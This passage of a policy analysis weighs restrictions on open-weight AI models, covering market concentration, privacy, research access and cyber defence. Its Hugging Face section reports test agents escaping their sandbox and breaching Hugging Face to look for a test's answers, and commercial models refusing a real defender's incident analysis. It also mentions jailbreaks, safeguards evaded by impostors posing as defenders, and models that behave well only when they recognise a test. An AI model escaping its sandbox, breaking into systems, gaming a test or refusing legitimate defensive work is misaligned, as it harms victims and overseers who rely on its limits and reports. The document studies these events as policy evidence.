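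If r were 0.98, with a and m at 0.01 each and d at 0.5, the ban would prevent 1.5 units of harm, and perfect detection would raise this to 2. Nearly all the cost would fall on companies doing nothing wrong. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that Chinese models win customers largely on price. Any company with servers can offer them, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Firms that had to switch would lose these low prices.

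The formula does not apply to the harm that supporters of such a ban usually have in mind. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones, and says that several write less secure code depending on who the user is. These flaws could hurt a firm even if no one there intended harm, and a ban would protect the firms that obeyed it. The size of the gain would depend on how often such flaws lead to a breach and how much safer the replacement would be, not on whether the provider can see how its model is used.

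## Weighing the effect on market concentration

A restriction can prevent some harm and still fail to satisfy premise 5 if it does more harm than it prevents. One likely harm is that fewer companies would supply AI and could charge more for it.

### How a visibility rule would favour large hosts

Companies that host the same open-weight model compete on speed and price. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, name Groq, Cerebras and Together AI among them.

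If the law required the developer to see every request, hosts would have to send it their customers' text or stop offering the model. If they stopped, the developer would be the only seller, apart from cloud partners that sell on its behalf, which Nagle and Yue do not count as its competitors. Letting each host keep its own records would harm competition much less, because Together AI and its rivals could still undercut each other as long as each monitored for misuse. Much of the harm to competition therefore comes from requiring that the developer, rather than whichever company hosts the model, know how people use it.

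Even a rule on hosts would burden small hosts more than large ones. Software that sorts conversations is cheap, as Anthropic's Clio showed, but a host also needs people to investigate alerts, check identities and deal with the police. Suppose the smallest workable team costs $5 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). The team would cost less than 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue, but 25% of the revenue of a host that takes in $20 million a year.

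Kahn accepts that large companies comply more easily but doubts that this matters much. He writes that big restaurant chains also find food safety rules easier to follow than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is less reassuring about frontier models than about ordinary AI products, which thousands of firms can build. Only a handful of companies publish weights near the frontier, so customers would notice if two of them stopped.

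Hosting also gives a provider information that can improve its product. If students tell the tutoring app that its titration answers are wrong, the provider of a hosted model may receive the complaints. If the firm runs a downloaded copy instead, it keeps the complaints and can use them to retrain its own version. A visibility rule that pushed the firm onto a hosted service could also give the provider this information. If Anthropic is right that SenseTime bought some records of this kind, they have a market value.

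Usage data may not give anyone a lasting lead. Nagle and Yue found that the best open models typically matched the best closed ones within three to six months, even though developers of open models see little of how people use downloaded copies. Distillation may explain some of that speed. Lawmakers could also reduce the advantage by forbidding providers to use records kept for safety to train or price their products, though they would need some way to check compliance.

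### What open models save their users

Nagle and Yue compared the prices, use and benchmark scores of models on OpenRouter, the service that passes requests to many models. On average, closed models cost about six times as much as open ones but scored only about 10% higher. They processed 80% of the tokens on average and earned more than 95% of the revenue. If the tutoring firm paid $1,000 a month to use an open model through a host, a closed one would cost it about $6,000 at the average price gap.

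Nagle and Yue then looked for users who had chosen a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. Moving these users to the open model would have cut average prices by more than 70%. They estimate that doing this across the whole market would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion depending on the method. That estimate is based on data from a service that handles just under 1% of the market. Benchmarks also miss things that customers pay for, such as a supplier they trust, and the study could not separate these reasons from habit or the cost of switching.

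The $24.8 billion is money that users could have saved by switching to open models but did not, so a ban in 2025 would not have taken it from them. Nagle and Yue also estimated the cost of moving people who already used open models to closed ones, and got between $350 million and $1.23 billion. That is much closer to what a complete ban would have cost users that year, but it is probably too low, because it leaves out models that people run on their own machines and models that they have retrained. It also relies on 2025 prices, and closed providers might charge more without cheaper rivals.

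Use of open models has grown a lot since then. The investor Tunguz (2025) found that their share of OpenRouter's tokens stayed between 22% and 25% during 2025, apart from a brief rise to 35%, and concluded that even drastic price differences did not fully shift demand. In a snapshot published in June and updated in July, Tunguz (2026) found that open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens he could classify as open or closed. The House committees' figure for American requests in August was similar, at 60%.

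Token share overstates how much revenue has shifted to open models. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, their 30.9% of tokens would bring in about 73% of the revenue. OpenRouter also attracts developers who can change models within a day, and Tunguz notes that use of open models jumps whenever a new one comes out. Large companies with long contracts may behave quite differently.

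These figures allow a rough test of premise 5. Suppose a ban on open models cost users $1.2 billion a year. In the earlier pandemic example, a restriction saved 75 expected lives a year if the annual chance of disaster was one in 10,000, so the ban would cost $16 million per expected life saved. If the chance were one in a million, it would cost $1.6 billion per expected life saved. A government might well pay $16 million, but $1.6 billion would be hard to defend when the same money could save far more people in other ways.

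### A model of openness and lock-in

Past prices do not show how developers would react to a new rule. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) studies developers' reactions mathematically. In its model, one established developer sells access to one deployer, such as the tutoring firm. In a second period, a rival offers the firm an equally capable AI model for a low fee.

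The established developer chooses a high or a low fee and a level of openness, η. Openness covers weights, documentation, tools and licence rights. The firm decides how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model for its students, and more effort leads to more use. In the first period the effort costs the firm

**cQ² / (1 + η)**

where c is a constant, so openness makes adaptation cheaper. But the firm can also reuse what the developer has published when it adapts the rival's model later. Against this, the firm learns the habits and weaknesses of the first model by using it, and this experience does not transfer. If k is the strength of this learning, the firm stays with the established developer when

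**kQ ≥ η**

The firm stays with its old model if its experience with that model helps it at least as much as published knowledge would help it switch.

If learning is weak, the developer does best to open everything, charge the high fee, and let the customer leave. If learning is stronger, it still charges the high fee but restricts openness to keep the customer. If learning is even stronger, it cuts the fee and opens up again, because heavy early use will tie the customer to it anyway.

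Forcing developers to be open can therefore backfire. With Xu and colleagues' example values and k = 0.25, their formulas give the following results. A developer that is free to choose charges the low fee, and the firm's effort is 5.1 in the first period and 12.9 in the second. If the law requires full openness, the developer can't keep the customer, so it charges the high fee while it can. Effort falls to 3.1 in the first period and rises to 14.1 in the second. Xu and colleagues call it an "openness trap" when the early loss to society outweighs the later gain. The trap can disappear if the firm's experience carries over to the rival's model.

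A visibility rule works in the opposite direction, by holding openness down. Xu and colleagues do not analyse such a rule, but their condition implies that if η were zero, the customer would never leave, because kQ would always be at least as large as η. A ban on publishing weights would not push η to zero, because a hosted developer can still publish documentation and tools, but it would make adaptation more expensive and leaving harder.

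The paper supports a claim about lock-in better than one about concentration. It models a single customer and assumes a rival will arrive, and Xu and colleagues say it does not predict dominance of the whole market. It also assumes that the developer sets the price of running its model. Other hosts can undercut that price once the weights are public, so the paper leaves out the competition that makes open models cheap on OpenRouter.

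### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the companies they regulate. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, has alleged regulatory capture most often. According to Kahn, Sacks believes Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Sacks says a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and that models would queue for approval while China moved ahead.

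In the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Mike Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while supporting measures that would make it much harder for open models to compete. He mainly objects to Amodei's proposal to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. He argues that if mandatory tests catch dangerous abilities however a model got them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also warns that mandatory testing can become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. He concedes that controls on chip exports are not aimed at a business model, and that the tests would apply to Claude too.

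Amodei partly answered this in Anthropic's July statement. He wrote that a ban on American firms' use of Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal." He also agreed that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He wanted to stop distillation to keep China from coming within a few months of the American frontier, not to make open models safer. Masnick is therefore right that a crackdown does little about misuse, but he does not refute Amodei's reason. A test would also catch dangerous abilities only in models whose developers submitted to it.

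In August, Amodei replied to Sacks and other critics that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors, according to Kahn. Many of the rules it has supported exempt firms below some level of revenue or training cost, or cover only the most capable models. Anthropic also backed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that did not comply. Axios reports that OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. A company that wanted rules only for its rivals would be unlikely to choose the version that cost it more, although a rich company can afford the tests more easily than a poorer one.

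The exemptions protect startups and universities, but the strongest price competition comes from companies such as Moonshot and Z.AI, whose models are too capable to be exempt. A rule can therefore exempt every small firm and still restrict the companies that keep Anthropic's prices down. That may be justified if those companies' models are dangerous, which a well-designed test would help determine. The charge that closed providers are acting in self-interest doesn't settle whether the models are dangerous, but it is a good reason to have someone else design the test and interpret the results.

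### Who gains if the weights stay open

The companies on the other side have commercial interests too. The signatories of the letter that Microsoft published include chip makers such as AMD and Intel, cloud companies such as Amazon and CoreWeave, and Together AI and Fireworks AI, which run open models for customers. All of them could earn more if people run more models in more places.

*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) explains the interests of three signatories. Nvidia sells the chips that open models need. Two of its big customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, want to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips. Firms that run open models could in time become Nvidia's main customers. Replit sells a programming platform built on other companies' models, and one of its executives said Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". OpenAI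 had to work closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, and Forlini suggests it fears that officials will decide which models companies may offer.

OpenAI's position is the hardest to interpret because it signed the letter while warning policymakers about open models. A spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI sees open source as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, but the company has not explained how that would work.

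### How far open weights spread power

Supporters of open weights claim that publishing a model takes power away from a few large companies. This is partly true of power over how models are used. A small firm that could never train its own model can adapt a downloaded copy, choose among several hosts, and keep the copy if the developer changes its terms.

Concentration among the companies that build models is a separate question. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, notes that Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, reportedly planned to invest $60 billion to $65 billion, mostly in AI. Foster sees openness as a way for heavily funded companies to compete for position, and calls this "strategic market openness". Some critics go further and call it "open washing", meaning that a company looks generous while strengthening its hold on the industry.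 Foster criticizes the large firms' power but expects some of their knowledge to spread as they compete, so that outsiders can learn from published models and sometimes catch up.

Amodei makes a similar point from a closed company's side. He told his critics that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running strong models takes so much computing. Open models only partly solve this, he said, because they need computing too. Nvidia's recent spending fits that view, since one of the richest companies in the world is paying for much of the alternative to the other rich companies. According to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI*, Nvidia made a $6 billion deal with the startup Poolside in August 2026 to support open AI in the United States.

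A developer that publishes weights for strategic reasons can also stop. Meta did so in April 2026 with Muse Spark, which it offered only through its own apps and an interface, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship in November. Neither company can recall the weights it had already published. This permanence makes a dangerous release worse, but it also protects customers from a supplier that changes its mind.

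Most of the leading open-model companies are Chinese. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese laboratories handled more than 45% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens by April 2026. Among open releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models carry the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of the American ones. Some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models.

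Leadership among open developers changes quickly. Tunguz reported that DeepSeek's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from nearly 80% in early 2025 to about 40% by the end of the year, but it lost ground mainly to Qwen and other Chinese models. For an American firm, open weights therefore reduce dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic and increase dependence on developers under Chinese law. This dependence is limited because the firm already has the files, but it will need someone to publish the next version.

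### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Most open models reach users through one site, Hugging Face. In September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy the company for about $12.93 billion, including up to $1 billion to retain employees. Nvidia said that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used the platform, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*.

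In October, Reuters reported that the Justice Department was asking how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition. Two unnamed sources said officials had asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to the Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials are also looking at how Nvidia could use the platform to harm rivals, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers*. Nvidia already has the largest share of the AI chip market and has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic.

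The purchase had not gone through by late November, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. The Straits Times' *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia* still listed the review alongside a broader antitrust investigation of the company. Such an inquiry does not mean Nvidia has broken the law, and it may end without a lawsuit.

Jensen Huang has pledged that Hugging Face will stay open to other companies' models, clouds and chips, and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it (Asianet Newsable, *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*). That pledge depends on who runs Nvidia. Huang resigned as chief executive in November and soon returned, but in the meantime developers wondered whether his successor would share his enthusiasm. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, promised that its work would continue whoever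 led Nvidia.

The deal matters for visibility rules because a law that made repositories check the identity of everyone who downloads a strong model would give Hugging Face's owner a list of which companies use which models. A chip maker could use that list to find firms about to buy a rival's hardware, or to learn which new models were gaining customers. A government that imposed such a duty would need to keep the records away from Nvidia's sales staff, or give them to an independent body.

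### Trading legal protection for open releases

The Manhattan Institute proposes a deal meant to serve both security and competition. American AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which normally limits cooperation between competitors, so they can work together against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, a company that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. American open releases are currently voluntary and irregular, so developers can't plan around them.

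The first half of the deal would improve visibility where providers already have some, because companies that could safely share information might find networks of fraudulent accounts sooner. The second half would reduce visibility for the published models. Nobody would watch how people used them, so their safety would depend on the evaluation.

The published models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and different enough from the companies' best products to reveal no secrets. The Manhattan Institute believes such models are possible but admits the range is narrow. It cites one encouraging case, in which CAISI tests found that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model did. That is evidence that an American open model can be comparatively secure, but not that customers would prefer it to Qwen.

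The safe harbour could help companies collude, because those allowed to discuss fraudulent accounts could also discuss prices or agree to treat an awkward competitor's customers as suspicious. The protection would have to cover only specified kinds of information, and an outsider would have to monitor the exchange. The trade is also voluntary, so a company would accept it only if cooperation was worth more than keeping its weights private. The required models would have to be weak enough for companies to agree to release them, but good enough to draw customers away from the Chinese ones.

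Governments could instead spend money to increase competition. The July letter calls for computing power for startups and researchers, and for shared datasets and testing tools, which would lower the cost of building models. Subsidising customers' use of existing models might backfire. Xu and colleagues found that a developer can respond by raising its fee by more than the subsidy and becoming less open, leaving the customer worse off.

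The Manhattan Institute's plan also needs an independent evaluator and a standard for it to apply. Axios noted in July that no detailed safety standards existed for American models, and the government had still not published its testing rules in September. A company that claimed the safe harbour would be promising to publish models that had passed the evaluation, but it could not know what passing required until there was a standard.

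## Weighing privacy, customer control, research and defence

Some customers use an open-weight model because its developer can't see what they type, although this is a loss in the visibility argument. An assessment of premise 5 therefore has to include what a restriction would take from these customers, from researchers who study published weights, and from security teams that use open models to investigate attacks.

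### Why organisations run their own models

A hospital that wants AI to summarise patients' notes, or a law firm that wants it to search a client's documents, can keep those files in the building by running an open-weight model on its own machines. A government has an extra reason to want its own copy, because a foreign supplier may have to stop serving it, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. Tse and colleagues also mention users who lack a reliable internet connection and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect.

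It is less clear how many organisations choose open models for privacy. For *Open source technology in the age of AI*, McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and another charity surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries. Of the respondents, 63% said their organisations used an open-source AI model as of January 2025, and 76% expected their organisations to use more open-source AI. Satisfied users mainly cited performance and ease of use, and 60% of respondents said open-source AI cost less to implement. McKinsey's summary does not mention privacy as a reason, and 62% of respondents had concerns about cybersecurity.

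The evidence on control is a little more direct. In Linux Foundation's *The Essential Role of Open Source in Sovereign AI*, 45% of respondents called open source essential to sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or organisation controls for itself, and 44% called it very important. But the Linux Foundation supports open-source projects, and the question covered open source in general. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists data privacy as a reason for adoption but gives no figures. An engineering leader at the software company Chainguard told ITPro that organisations in heavily regulated industries use open-source AI tools because of their transparency. These sources suggest that privacy and control matter a great deal to some organisations, but that cost and performance matter to more organisations.

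Hosted providers can meet part of this need. Zero data retention, which leaves the provider no copy of the text, may satisfy many hospitals, but Anthropic no longer offers it for its strongest models. A law requiring providers to know how people use their models would probably have to end zero data retention more widely. Anyone who would let hospitals use it already accepts that providers will know less about how their models are used, for the sake of privacy.

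Running a model yourself also has drawbacks. Tse and colleagues report that retraining a model on common, harmless data can accidentally weaken its safeguards. If the tutoring firm retrained a downloaded model on ordinary chemistry questions, the model might become more willing to explain how to make a poison, and the firm might not notice. Many products also depend on the same few open models, so one undiscovered flaw could cause failures in all of them at about the same time.

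### The chat logs in the New York Times case

A provider that stores conversations to detect misuse may later have to keep them or hand them over for another purpose. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI. In spring 2025, the New York court hearing the case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output logs, including those it would normally have deleted, because they might show how ChatGPT used news articles.

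According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and businesses that used the programming interface without zero data retention. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. Under the order, it would have kept a conversation about divorce that a user had deleted, even though she had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers or those with zero data retention, so an organisation with one of these contracts could avoid its effects without running its own model.

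OpenAI and the news organisations later agreed to end the duty from September 26, 2025, on terms set out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI could resume deleting new chats, but had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the news organisations had named. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that it kept the saved data in a separate system, open only to a small legal and security team, and would use it only to meet legal obligations.

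The plaintiffs also wanted to examine conversations. OpenAI offered to search for the ones involving the news organisations and hand over only those. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the offer, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision and dismissed OpenAI's privacy objection. His ruling of January 5, 2026 required OpenAI to produce 20 million logs with identifying details removed. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) notes that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, so the sample was at most 0.2% of the total.

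The lawsuit has continued since the order ended. In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*). OpenAI called the allegations false and said it was defending its users' privacy. It was still contesting the penalties in August (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). In early November, the parties were waiting for a ruling that could settle the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

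The case is good evidence that people with no interest in preventing misuse can get access to stored conversations, even when the provider objects. It is weaker evidence of harm to users, because OpenAI had to remove identifying details. This protects users imperfectly, because people often describe their illnesses, jobs and families in the conversations.

A court could also order a hospital to hand over logs from its own downloaded model. But the hospital, unlike a hosted provider's customer, would decide how long to keep them, subject to any legal duty. Its logs would cover only its own use, whereas a provider's collection contains the conversations of millions of people and is much more attractive to thieves. The hospital would also control how its logs were reused, whereas a provider's customers depend on company policy. OpenAI says that it doesn't train on business data by default and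 that consumers can opt out. A law that forced people onto hosted services would need to limit what providers could do with the text.

### How far analysis can avoid personal data

Defenders of visibility can reply that a provider does not need to read anyone's messages. Anthropic's Clio, for example, shows staff only the names and sizes of groups of similar conversations. That is enough for a provider that wants to know whether people use its model for homework or for programming.

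But the software still has to process the original text, so the notes would leave the hospital. Clio also discards the small groups in which dangerous users would appear. To catch those users, a provider has to examine individual conversations and link them to accounts.

Most of the conversations a provider examined would probably be innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people use a service and 30 of them want help with a weapon. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of those 30 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 27 dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than 97% of the alerts would be false. Somebody would have to read the conversations or question the customers to tell the dangerous people from the harmless ones. Any search for rare offenders among many ordinary users faces this problem.

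Restricting open models would raise the share of alerts that are false if it mainly moved ordinary users to monitored services. Another million such users would add about 1,000 false alerts, and few real ones if the most dangerous people had found another unmonitored model. The new users would then lose privacy for little gain in safety.

Deployers could do some of this analysis themselves. The tutoring firm could run software like Clio on its own server and send the model's developer a monthly count of topics and failures. The developer would learn how people used its model without receiving any student's question, and nobody would have to restrict the weights. But these reports would not reveal a person who wanted to hide their use of the model.

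### What researchers can do with the weights

Users of a hosted model normally see its answers but not the calculations that produced them. A model converts words into long lists of numbers, which it transforms in many steps. A researcher with the weights can record the numbers at each step, change some of them, and see how the answer changes. This is one method of interpretability research, which tries to explain how models work internally.

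For example, a researcher might suspect that a model behaves well only when it recognises a safety test. She could give it pairs of tasks that differ only in whether they look like tests, find the internal activity that differs, and suppress it. If the model then misbehaved on the tests, that would be evidence that its earlier good behaviour had depended on recognising them. Through an ordinary interface, she could compare the model's answers but could not examine or suppress its internal activity.

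| What a researcher might want to do | Hosted interface | Published weights | Weights, training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study answers to chosen questions | Yes, within the provider's rules | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat the study on the same model years later | Only if the provider keeps the model available | Yes | Yes |
| Record and change the model's internal activity | Normally no | Yes | Yes |
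| Test whether retraining removes the safeguards | Only if the provider allows retraining | Yes | Yes |
| Trace a behavior to the training data | No | Rarely | Often |
| Train the model again from the beginning | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

Tse and colleagues emphasise that published weights let outsiders attack a model with the tools criminals would use and compare the developer's claims with how the model behaves. They concede that weights alone do not let anyone repeat the training. CSET adds that many researchers lack the computing power to run or adapt open models at scale.

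This outside scrutiny also provides visibility, but into what a model can do, whereas a provider's logs show what its users do. Suppose a developer hid a flaw that made its model write insecure code for certain customers. Monitoring users for misuse would probably miss it, because the customers would have done nothing wrong. A researcher with the weights could run the model thousands of times with different customers' names and compare the code. Conversely, studying the weights cannot identify a user who asks for help with a virus.

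Governments benefit from this as well. The British and American institutes could test GLM-5.2 independently because anyone could download it. If Z.AI had offered the model only as a hosted service, the institutes could still have sent it questions, but Z.AI could have seen the tests, changed the model or blocked their accounts. Stopping companies from publishing weights could therefore leave a government knowing less about foreign models.

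A hosted provider could give selected researchers deeper access to a model without publishing its weights, as Shevlane's theory of structured access allows. That would preserve much of the research benefit of open weights, but the provider would choose the researchers and might exclude those most likely to embarrass it. An independent body could choose them instead, though it would need the power to make companies cooperate.

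### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with a test called ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to have no general internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to July 9–13.

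Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's processing software, letting them run their own code on one of its machines. They stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models.

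AI software that sorts security alerts helped Hugging Face notice the intrusion. The company then sent more than 17,000 recorded events to leading commercial models for analysis. The logs contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which helped staff work out what the attackers had done, which credentials they had touched and which activity was a decoy. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. No stolen credentials or attack data left its systems.

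Anthropic's safeguards blocked a real defender, although the espionage group of September 2025 had got past them by claiming to be doing defensive work. A provider that judges requests only by their text will find it hard to block such impostors without also blocking victims who are defending themselves. The Indian Express reports that several security researchers and industry leaders had already complained that the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models hindered defensive work.

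One remedy is to let verified customers ask the provider for an exception. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, considers this inadequate in an emergency: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Even with an exception, Hugging Face would have had to send the stolen credentials to another company during the break-in. But if it had arranged the exception beforehand, it could at least have started the analysis with the hosted models.

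Hugging Face wrote that the case was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and vet, before an incident, a model they can run themselves. That is harder for a small hospital than for Hugging Face, which has its own computing equipment and specialist staff. Hugging Face also runs the main public site for open models and benefits when people use them, though OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models when the two companies' security teams first spoke.

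A single case can show that an open model is useful to defenders when hosted ones refuse to help, but not how often this happens or how much more damage the attack would have done if the analysis had taken days. It is weak evidence against a ban on future releases, because GLM-5.2 was already public, but much stronger evidence against a ban on American firms' use of Chinese models. Under such a ban, Hugging Face would have broken the law by using GLM-5.2 unless emergencies were exempt.

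The attack also weakens the claim that a provider knows what its own models are doing. OpenAI was running these models on its own systems and wrote that its security team found the unusual activity internally. But Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until after Hugging Face went public on July 16. The first signs of their involvement reportedly appeared over the weekend of July 18 and 19, almost a week after the attack ended.

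### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The industry letter of July 2026 claims that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. The Hugging Face case at least partly fits that claim for cybersecurity. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei replied that the opposite is at least as likely, using biology as his example. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He thinks defence would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use.

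The two fields differ mainly in how long it takes to put a defence in place once someone finds it. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials within days. A vaccine has to go through trials, then factories have to make it and clinics have to give it to billions of people. An open model might help scientists design the vaccine sooner, but it would do much less to speed up the later steps.

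Amodei's argument still depends on two claims that he does not demonstrate: that models will become good enough to guide the dangerous work, and that people without a specialist laboratory could do it. If practical skill remains the main obstacle, a model that explains the theory helps an attacker less than Amodei fears. He presents the asymmetry as a worry and says that tests before release should settle such questions. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a country could vaccinate its population, so they could not fully settle the question.

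Open models also have a drawback in cybersecurity. A software company can send out a fix in minutes, but many customers install it late or never. Attackers can use the same open models as defenders to target customers who have not installed it.

Restricting access would probably hurt defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. The laboratories that develop vaccines are few and mostly known in advance, so a provider or a public body could verify them before an outbreak. Anthropic's cases suggest that verification would be difficult, since researchers with uncertain aims can look much like legitimate ones, but a few days' delay for checks would rarely matter much. In cybersecurity, almost any organisation can be attacked, often at a weekend and without warning, and it may need a capable model within the hour.

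A rule could therefore reasonably be stricter about biology than about hacking, but one set of weights may contain both abilities. If a developer published a model that excelled at both, a security team and someone planning a pandemic would download the same files. Developers could try to separate these abilities by filtering the training data or withholding a biology module, but neither method is dependable yet.
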